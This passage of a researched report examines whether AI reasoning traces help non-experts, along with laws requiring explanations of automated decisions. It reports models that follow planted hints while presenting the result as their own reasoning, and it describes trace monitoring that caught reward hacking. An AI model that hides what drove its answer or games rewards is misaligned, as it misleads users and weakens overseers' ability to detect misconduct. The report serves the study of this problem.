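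Ordinary training can also change which influences on an answer appear in the trace. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo-3 model from several stages of training. Dhoot and colleagues gave each version the same 100 questions with a simple hint, and repeated each question 20 times.

| Latest stage of training | Followed the hint | Of those, hint unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example responses | 19% | 43% |
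| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | 15% | 57% |
| Earning rewards for correct answers | 10% | 51% |

After the model had learned from example responses, its traces often described the conflict openly. In one trace, the model calculated that the answer was C, noted that the planted data gave B, and continued, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why." A reader with no knowledge of the subject could see that this was a poor reason. After the next stage, the model was more likely to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer and then present that answer as its own insight, which is much harder for a non-expert to notice.

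Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all questions on which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it, about 8, 9 and 5 percent. The finished model therefore gave fewer such answers than the model after the first stage, even though it left a larger share of its hint-driven answers unacknowledged. The scoring may also exaggerate what readers would miss, because the trace still mentioned the planted data in 76 percent of the finished model's unacknowledged cases. A careful reader could have learned from those traces that the data existed, but not that it had determined the answer.

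Developers can also train models to produce better traces. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained models so that information from the question had to reach the answer through the trace. The traces then revealed more shortcuts, and in some settings the models also followed fewer wrong hints.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model to write less mostly made its traces less faithful but left them nearly as useful for monitoring. Some methods, however, shortened traces by 40 to 65 percent with no loss of faithfulness.

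### Whether traces are a record of thought

Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked with Palod and Biswas on the false-trust experiment, argues that people should not read traces as thoughts. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kambhampati and colleagues trained models from scratch to solve mazes, using the written steps of a standard search algorithm as traces. Even models trained on correct traces often wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. Models trained on mazes paired with unrelated traces performed about as well, and in some cases better.

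A trace can therefore improve a model's answers without making sense as an explanation of them. But these models were trained on a single kind of puzzle. Commercial models learn from a wide range of human writing, in which words usually have their ordinary meanings, so their traces could be more meaningful. The results with the complex hints suggest that they sometimes are, since models wrote out the calculation they needed.

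Other evidence also suggests that commercial-style traces should not be taken literally. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), about 87 percent of the traces from three models contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average. To a reader, this can look like careful checking, but much of it may be repetition.

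Hesitation in a trace may still contain some information about the model's confidence, even if the answer never changes. The same researchers found a pattern inside the models that separated high from low stated confidence. Strengthening or weakening this pattern also changed how likely the models were to go back over an answer.

Safety researchers reply that traces can be useful without being a complete record. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), acknowledge that monitoring traces will miss some misbehavior but think the method is promising enough to preserve. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI team used GPT-4o to read the traces o3-mini produced while working on programming tasks. Reading the traces could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than looking only at o3-mini's actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

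The two positions can be reconciled, because a monitor can work if certain phrases appear more often when a model is cheating, even if the trace leaves out some of what led to the answer. The monitor also looks for a specific behavior, and the developer can investigate what it flags. Non-expert users have a harder task because they usually read one trace and want to know whether a medical or legal claim is true. A monitor's success at catching a model that writes about cheating on a programming test is weak evidence that displayed reasoning helps users judge such claims.

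The AI developer Anthropic writes that its alignment researchers treat reasoning traces "cautiously" and also look at how a model behaves when they change the conditions. Users can do something similar by asking the question again in a new conversation, without suggesting an answer.

Planted hints may make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading traces on naturally worded questions and found that they occur but are rare. It recommends using traces to flag or discount unreliable answers, not to certify that an answer is right. A non-expert following this advice would trust an answer less after seeing a bad trace, but no more after seeing a good one. That would be hard in practice, since people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted nearly every answer whose trace they found helpful.

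### What a summary adds to the problem

Most commercial products have a second model summarize the trace. If the summarizer sees only the trace, it cannot restore a reason that was left out, but it can remove one that was included. A trace of several thousand words might mention the user's own suggestion once, and a summarizer looking for the main steps could easily drop it. If 60 percent of traces included an acknowledgment of a hint, and summaries kept it in 70 percent of those cases, users would see it only 42 percent of the time.

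Outsiders rarely have both the hidden reasoning trace and the displayed summary for a commercial model, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares a small number of these pairs. Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the traces. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8, the model stated the answer before deriving it. One summary covered only the end of the trace, which was about how to format the answer and contained no mathematics.

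The problems came from a 2025 mathematics competition, so the model may have reproduced some of the answers from its training data. A reader would have some reason to suspect this if the trace opened with the answer, but not if they saw only a summary that presented an orderly derivation. The comparison covers too few traces, all on one subject, to show how often summaries mislead people.

A summary can also help users read traces that have drifted away from standard English, as some have. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI reported a case of misbehavior by its AI agents, it published "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' traces. Most users would need the same help, even though they would have to trust the interpreter.

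Developers have both the reasoning traces and the summaries, so they could measure what the summaries lose. They could run the hint test and count acknowledgments of the hint in each. They could also check how often summaries keep corrections, contradictions and expressions of doubt. Readers often overlook missing steps, so they are unlikely to notice such losses.

### How users rate true and false explanations

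In an early experiment, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (*Why Would You Suggest That?*, 2024) tested whether people can sense that an explanation is false. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose a headline. The participants saw suggestions from older OpenAI models in eleven styles, some with no explanation, some with an ordinary one, and some with one that the researchers had told the model to make false.

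People first rated each response separately, from 1 to 5, on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. Most ratings were favorable, and none of the three measures differed significantly between styles. When people then ranked responses side by side, they trusted those with deliberately false explanations less than those with ordinary ones. Chatbots usually show one response at a time, and people made no clear distinction between the styles when they rated responses that way.

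The experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasoning, but they acknowledge that this may be untrue. People may have ranked the deliberately false explanations lower because those sounded odd or irrelevant. An unfaithful explanation that sounds sensible, like the reworked arguments from OLMo-3, might have ranked well even in a side-by-side comparison. A headline also has no right answer, so the experiment measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

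### Whether a faithful trace would be enough

Even a faithful trace can mislead a non-expert, because the model may have reasoned from a false belief. For example, a model asked about two medicines might wrongly recall that one doesn't affect how the body breaks down the other, conclude that they are safe together, and show exactly that reasoning. The experts in *Joiner* may also have given their real reasons, but their conclusion didn't follow from the mouse studies.

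A faithful trace would reveal bad reasons that anyone can recognize, such as a guess or the user's own suggestion. It would also show which claim the answer depended on, so the user could look it up or ask a pharmacist about it. With an unfaithful trace, the user might confirm a claim that played no part in the answer and become more confident for no good reason.

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check a single answer, as Fok and Weld's maze example showed. But few medical or legal explanations prove their conclusions in a way a non-expert can follow.

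Even a sound proof is little help in predicting whether the model's next answer will be right if it doesn't show how the model reached this one. Someone who reads a clear account of the Euclidean algorithm may expect the model to handle much larger numbers equally well. That expectation would be wrong if the model had only remembered the answer to a familiar example. Faithfulness therefore matters more when a person is deciding whether to keep using a system than when they can check a single answer.

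Displayed reasoning can mislead users about whether a system took their circumstances into account. It might mention a user's kidney condition even though the condition had no effect on the recommended dose. The user could test this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the condition. If the dose stays the same, either the condition doesn't matter for that medicine or the system failed to account for it, and only someone who knows the medicine can tell which.

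## Interviews and records of how people use displayed reasoning

In most experiments so far, researchers put the reasoning on the screen and asked people to judge it or the answer beside it. Chatbot users have no such task and can take the answer without opening the reasoning panel. A display that works well in the laboratory helps only the people who read it. If it improves discrimination by 15 percentage points among readers, but only one user in ten opens the panel, the average improvement across all users is 1.5 points.

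### Whether people open and read the reasoning

No AI company appears to have published how many users open the "thinking" panel, how long they keep it open, or whether they open it more often when the answer is wrong.

The nearest public figures count people who use reasoning models, who may never look at the reasoning. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. Willison (2025) pointed out how few people must have been switching from the default model before then. Even after the rise, most free users had no reasoning to open on a typical day. These figures are more than a year old.

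*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested a tool that lets people view and edit a model's reasoning as a tree. A few remarks from participants suggest that habits vary. One reported skimming the reasoning in the ordinary interface. Another called seeing it "so important", while others thought it unnecessary. They had all joined a study about reasoning displays, so they probably paid more attention to the reasoning than most users do.

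### What users write back

Saved conversations show how people reply to a chatbot, but not what they read. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used two public collections to study how often users question what a chatbot tells them. They drew on ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, which users had made public, and WildChat conversations with ChatGPT, whose users had agreed to data collection. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

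A language model sorted the users' messages. A message counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), as challenging if it disputed the answer or proposed an alternative, and as accepting if the user carried on without doing either. About a quarter of the messages fit none of these categories, for instance because the answer made no checkable claim. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers.

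Users questioned 28.7 percent of answers, but nobody recorded which answers were right, so we can't tell whether users were catching most of the errors or objecting almost at random. The figure also excludes people who read an answer and never replied. People who looked the answer up elsewhere and then continued the conversation count as accepting it. A person who reviewed samples of the model's labels agreed with 89 percent of those for checking, 92 percent for challenging and 81 percent for accepting, but didn't measure how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

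Users were especially likely to question an answer in which the chatbot refused part of the request, with a ratio of challenges to acceptances about twice as high as for other answers. Users also questioned answers more often when they included disclaimers or web links. Expressions of uncertainty made little difference, raising the ratio of checks to acceptances by 10 percent and the ratio of challenges to acceptances by 4 percent.

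The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user did next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict users' responses from the features of the answer and scored 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based on the topic and purpose of the user's first message and how far the conversation had gone did slightly better, at 0.59.

Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five answers that a user could have questioned and replied to, users questioned about 71 percent or more of those answers. This group included 14.0 percent of the conversations that began with technical help but only 5.2 percent of those that began with writing. People who ask for technical help can often try the answer and see that it fails, which someone asking whether two medicines interact can't safely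 do.

ShareChat and WildChat users responded differently to answers whose records included reasoning. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and several other differences, ShareChat users were about 2 percentage points more likely to check these answers and 6 points more likely to challenge them than answers without reasoning. WildChat users were no more likely to check them and about 2 points less likely to challenge them. The two collections differ in their users, models and export formats, any of which could explain the different results. The records also don't show whether the reasoning appeared on the screen or whether the user opened it.

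In the ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT, users questioned 37.6 percent of answers from reasoning models and 32.5 percent of those from other models. This is weak evidence that displayed reasoning makes people more critical, because people may choose reasoning models for harder questions, which probably produce more answers worth disputing.

The same records suggest that users often have nothing to check. Almost 32 percent of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3 percent contained a written web address. The software that detected appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time, but after correcting for that, answers with such appeals still outnumber those with web addresses by about 16 to 1. Users may have seen more links, because the exports from ChatGPT and Gemini don't preserve source panels.

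Anthropic studied a related question using nearly 10,000 anonymized Claude conversations from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less*. In 12.3 percent of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that users in those conversations were 3.1 percentage points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They also gave more instructions and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal.

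The Decoder takes this to mean that people check polished output less. That is possible, but people can also test a working program by running it, which wouldn't show up in the chat. People who put more effort into their instructions may also get better results and have less to question.

One way to fill these gaps is to ask people what they are thinking as they chat. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), participants chatted for ten minutes and wrote down their reaction to each response and their reason for sending each message. Depending on the topic, 69 to 76 percent of the reactions were explicit approval. If the questions had known answers, researchers could use this method to learn whether people approved of right answers more often than wrong ones. However, asking people to explain their reactions probably makes them read more critically than usual.

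### When the reply falls short of the displayed thinking

Many people ask chatbots for help with personal problems, which have no known correct answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how visible thinking affects people's opinion of a chatbot in these conversations. In their experiment, 234 participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them, and received a short suggestion for each. They were not asked to look for errors.

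One group saw nothing before the suggestion. The other two saw a panel for five seconds containing a sentence or two of "thinking", which presented the chatbot's aims as either empathetic or expert. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote this text from a separate prompt about the chatbot's values and intentions. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the suggestions for all three groups, so the thinking did not show how the model arrived at them.

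| Average rating | Empathetic thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Wish to use it again (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Showing empathetic thinking made the chatbot seem warmer than showing no thinking, and showing expert thinking raised the score for understanding and trust. Cox and colleagues conclude that visible thinking can make a chatbot seem more competent, but they base this on participants' comments, and competence ratings did not differ significantly. The score for understanding and trust is only partly about trust, because three of its four questions are about whether the chatbot understood the person. Apparently, only the groups shown thinking had the five-second wait, and some of those participants took the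 pause as a sign of effort.

Some comments show people drawing unjustified conclusions from the displayed text. One participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. The expert thinking referred to "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", and the suggestion was to set aside time each week for calls or visits. Another participant said of the displayed thoughts, "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources." The researchers had told the model to mention reliable knowledge, but their procedure included no check that the suggestions drew on any.

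Displayed thinking could also disappoint users by raising their expectations. One participant who saw the expert version expected a strategic, personal response and was disappointed because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Another, who saw the empathetic version, had expected a more empathetic and personal answer. People in the group without thinking also complained that the suggestions were generic, but they had not seen any thinking that led them to expect more.

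Disappointment of this kind could protect users if it made them doubt a poor answer, but only when the reply is visibly thin. A long, confident wrong answer would match the effort on display, so the user would have no reason to be disappointed.

### Watching an agent work

People have more reason to follow the reasoning of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task for them in many steps, for example by writing code or visiting websites. An agent may work for several minutes, and a person who notices a mistake can stop it.

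In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about what they did during such waits. They asked each person to describe two or three recent waits. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and eleven said they switched to other work, so at least nine reported doing both at one time or another. Seven mentioned their phone or social media.

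Watching the traces sometimes helped participants catch mistakes. One person saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But most found the traces illegible, and one who lacked a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work and said, "I basically trust it." The participants were regular users of AI agents at a technology company, so most non-expert users would probably find the traces even harder to read. The interviews also depend on memory, and participants can't report errors they missed.

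### Showing the choices an agent made without asking

Even a faithful, readable trace may not alert a user to the choice that matters. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the website, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the entrance, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state. Nothing in the steps was false, but the teacher didn't know residency affected the price.

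One remedy is to list such choices separately. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat window that sits beside the agent's own. A second model reads the agent's reasoning and output as the agent works, and Sidecar shows short cards naming decisions the user's instructions left open and ideas the user might want to explore. In the paper's example, an agent building a potluck website chose a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring.

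Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. The researchers encouraged them to do whatever they normally would while waiting.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
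| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants said Sidecar helped them find unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Participants opened 45 of the 112 cards and ideas, or 40 percent. This is one of the few published figures on how often people open such material, but it comes from a session of about 15 minutes with an unfamiliar tool, and five people mentioned its novelty. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, which would be a problem if the cards left out an important choice.

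The test measured attention and opinions, but not whether the videos and web tools were any better or whether the cards named the most important decisions. Participants had the side chat and the cards together, so the benefit may have come mainly from having somewhere to write down ideas.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues more directly tested the effect of showing alternative analyses. They asked 48 non-experts who knew some statistics to estimate a relationship in a dataset before and after seeing an AI system's analysis. Participants saw a single defensible analysis in one task, and three or nine in the other that differed in choices such as which statistical model to use.

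The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates toward the displayed result. Someone who first estimates 2, sees a result of 10 and then estimates 6 has moved halfway, so the result has a weight of 0.5. People gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight when they saw several analyses. They also spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit.

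The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result of the nine, so relying on it was bound to look like a mistake. An agent that chose a typical analysis would have done less harm. The experiment gives more convincing evidence that people rarely think of specific alternatives unaided. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model. This fits Park's finding that readers often overlook missing steps.

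The researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) all said they delegated more to an agent when they could see that its decisions were relevant and productive. One said that when the agent set out the options with reasons, they followed its top recommendation 80 percent of the time. These researchers could judge the options for themselves, but for a non-expert, a well-presented list might only make the recommended option more persuasive.

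How much a display helps non-expert users depends largely on the kind of choice it shows. They often can't tell whether an agent's technical choice was sound, but they can correct a wrong assumption about their own circumstances once they see it. In the Sidecar test, a designer with no coding background thought cards about an algorithm were irrelevant, because she had deliberately left those decisions to the agent. She wanted to know where the spacing and the font had come from. The teacher in the aquarium example doesn't need any expertise to say whether the children live in the state.

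## Laws that require automated decisions to be explained

Several laws require organizations to explain automated decisions or advice, partly so that people can use what they know about their own case. Someone refused a loan, for example, usually can't judge the lender's scoring model but does know whether the lender has their correct salary and address. The table lists the main laws in the EU and the United States as of early December 2026.

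| Law | Who must explain, and to whom | What they must explain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organization responsible for an automated decision, to the person it concerns | The logic involved | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The supplier of a high-risk AI system, to the organization using it | How to interpret and use the output | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
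| AI Act, Article 50 | The supplier of a chatbot, to its users | That they are dealing with an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organization that bases a decision on a high-risk system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force since August 2026, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A lender, to an applicant it refuses | The specific reasons | In force |
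| 21st Century Cures Act (US) | A software maker, to a health professional | The basis of each recommendation | In force, as a condition of an exemption |

None of these laws routinely requires anyone to test whether people understand the explanation. One sentence in the American guidance on medical software comes closest to requiring this.

### A refusal over €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of credit. The person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law doesn't define this phrase, and the leading ruling on its meaning is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

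A woman, called CK in the judgment, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But the score indicated very good credit, so it did not explain the refusal.

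A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding it. Neither a complex formula nor "the detailed description of all the steps" is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The court suggested that the company could do this by saying how much a change in the data would have changed the result.

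In CK's case, such an explanation might read, to use an invented example, "You have lived at your address for one year. If you had lived there for three, you would have passed." The court's suggestion is useful because CK could check the length of time against her lease and correct it if it was wrong. She could also argue that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse someone a €10 contract. The formula might contain the same information, but she would have to work it out herself.

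But CK can't tell from a short explanation whether it is true. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain the real one. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official can therefore check the explanation, but CK had to go to court to get this. The CJEU's decision came more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favor in October 2019.

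The right to an explanation also applies to companies that only calculate scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The rules could still change, because the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026.

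### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, grading students and scoring people's credit. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, also counts as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the supplier of such a system (the "provider") to give the organization that uses it (the "deployer") instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how staff should oversee it. If a hospital buys a hiring tool, the hospital receives these instructions, and a rejected candidate may never see them. The instructions must be comprehensible to deployers, but Article 13 doesn't require the provider to test whether deployers understand them. Much of the content is more like a fingerprint examiner's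 test scores, which influenced mock jurors, than an explanation of how the system reached a particular answer.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a human makes the final decision, such as when a bank employee refuses a loan after reading an AI system's assessment. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

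Of the three, only Article 50 applies to ordinary chatbots. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but it doesn't require a chatbot to give reasons for its answers.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed some of the EU AI Act's rules because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules for Annex III uses, including Article 13, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not delayed. The transparency rules generally apply from August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

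The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, so it doesn't delay Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter. But one of the delayed sections contains the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. If that argument is right, nobody can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027.

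### One American refusal notice

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, has required US lenders to explain why they refuse an application. The lender must state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

In an invented example, a lender scores personal loan applications on five factors and approves those with at least 150 points. One applicant gets 123 and is denied. The official commentary on Regulation B, the act's main regulation, lets the lender choose which reasons to give for the denial by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed.

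| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 18 | 35 | 17 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| Record of payments | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| **Total** | **123** | **155** | **32** |

The central part of the notice could then read:

> We are unable to approve your application for a $10,000 loan. The principal reasons for our decision are:
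> 1. Excessive obligations in relation to income
> 2. Length of employment

Both phrases come from a sample form provided by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The form has a checklist of common reasons and a space for others (CFPB, 2024). The lender couldn't simply write that the applicant had failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* explains that such statements are not specific enough.

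But lenders don't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the CFPB's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. The American Bar Association adds that the connection between the reasons and the refusal doesn't have to be clear to the applicant. The rule therefore doesn't require that applicants fully understand the refusal, or that lenders test whether they do.

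Because of this omission, the applicant in the example might pay off enough debt to raise the first factor from 18 points to 35 and still be refused, since the new total would be only 140. From the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, the applicant could have learned which changes would be enough. The American notice is more useful if the lender has made a mistake about the applicant. Someone with few debts who reads "excessive obligations" has good reason to ask what the lender has on file.

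The lender must also give the real reasons, which is harder when a complex model makes the decision. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) discusses the CFPB's example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of their profession. In the CFPB's view, a lender that ticked "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" because some professions pay less would probably break the rule, since the algorithm counted the profession itself. The lender would have to write the profession as the reason in the form's open space.

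According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the CFPB repeated in May 2026 that lenders using complex models must still give specific, accurate reasons for adverse actions. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the CFPB's circulars.

### Medical advice that a professional can review

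In American medical law, a good enough explanation can help exempt software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, is the agency's current, nonbinding guidance on the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

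- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as the readings from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

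To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should show relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader.

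This standard is demanding. Like Lord Cooper's rule for expert witnesses, it requires the means to test a conclusion. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance. The software still doesn't meet the standard, because doctors can't see which information it took from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also don't know enough about the cases to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. In a second example, software ranks treatments for depression using published studies. It fails because it neither supplies the full studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient.

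The FDA doesn't apply the exemption to urgent decisions, since a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't make clear which decisions are urgent.

The FDA's only guidance on whether doctors can actually carry out the review is that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases." The agency doesn't specify which cases, or how many doctors would have to succeed. A developer could supply everything on the FDA's list without measuring whether doctors reject the software's wrong recommendations more often than its right ones.

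Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers can't qualify for this exemption, however well it explains them, because according to the guidance it meets the definition of a device. One of the guidance's examples of software that can be exempt lets a health professional enter several drug names and see the known interactions. A tool that gave a patient recommendations based on the same information would be a device. The FDA might not review that tool in advance, because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

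A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because the definition of a medical device depends on what the maker intends the product to do. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The FDA paper treats tools for patients as potentially riskier than tools for professionals. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this is because patients may not know enough to recognize a wrong output.

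The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that it is not even draft guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington thinks a formal policy could take months or years.

### Contesting, checking and supervising

These laws require different explanations because people use them for different purposes.

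CK and the loan applicant needed to contest a decision someone else had already made. To do so, they had to know which facts had affected it, and they were well placed to notice if one was wrong. A doctor has to check a recommendation before acting on it, which takes medical knowledge, evidence and time. An organization supervising a hiring system needs to know how often it is wrong and for which candidates. It can't learn this from the explanation of a single case.

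The measure of success would also differ for each purpose. One could judge refusal notices by how many mistaken refusals people get reversed, and medical explanations by whether doctors accept more right recommendations than wrong ones. Most experiments with AI explanations and reasoning traces concern checking an answer, so they are weaker evidence about whether a refusal notice helps someone correct a lender's records.

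A chatbot's thinking text does not fulfill any of these duties by itself. Most conversations don't trigger a duty to give reasons, because nobody is making a decision about the user. But a lender might have a chatbot assess loan applications and send each refused applicant the model's reasoning. A full trace would come close to the step-by-step description that the CJEU found insufficient. A summary might be short and clear enough, but EU and US law both require the reasons that affected the decision, and a summary of an unfaithful trace won't contain them. In the hint tests, a planted letter often changed a model's answer, but the trace contained other reasons. If an applicant's profession influenced the model in the same way, the trace might list only debts, and a lender that copied it into the notice would be giving the wrong reason.

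The lender could run the same application several times with a different profession, and then with smaller debts. If the result changed, the lender would have evidence about which facts mattered. It could also tell the applicant what would have led to approval, as the CJEU suggested, without showing the model's reasoning.

Thinking text might list relevant facts about the patient for a doctor, but it would not include the clinical studies or validation results that the FDA expects unless the maker added them. A model could write that a treatment is "well supported by research", but the doctor would still need to see the research. If the reader is a patient, the exemption is unavailable whatever the text includes.

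Supervisors could use reasoning traces to find cases worth investigating, as developers do when they monitor models for cheating. But Article 13 will require a provider to state how accurate its system is, which it can establish only by comparing many of the system's answers with the correct ones.

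## Disclosure rules for deployed systems, weighed against the findings

When a chatbot answers an ordinary question, the laws on automated decisions let the company show any reasoning it likes, or none. Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed, in whole or in part, seven rules that could fill this gap. Applying each rule to the same case can show what users would see on the screen.

### A tenant with six days left

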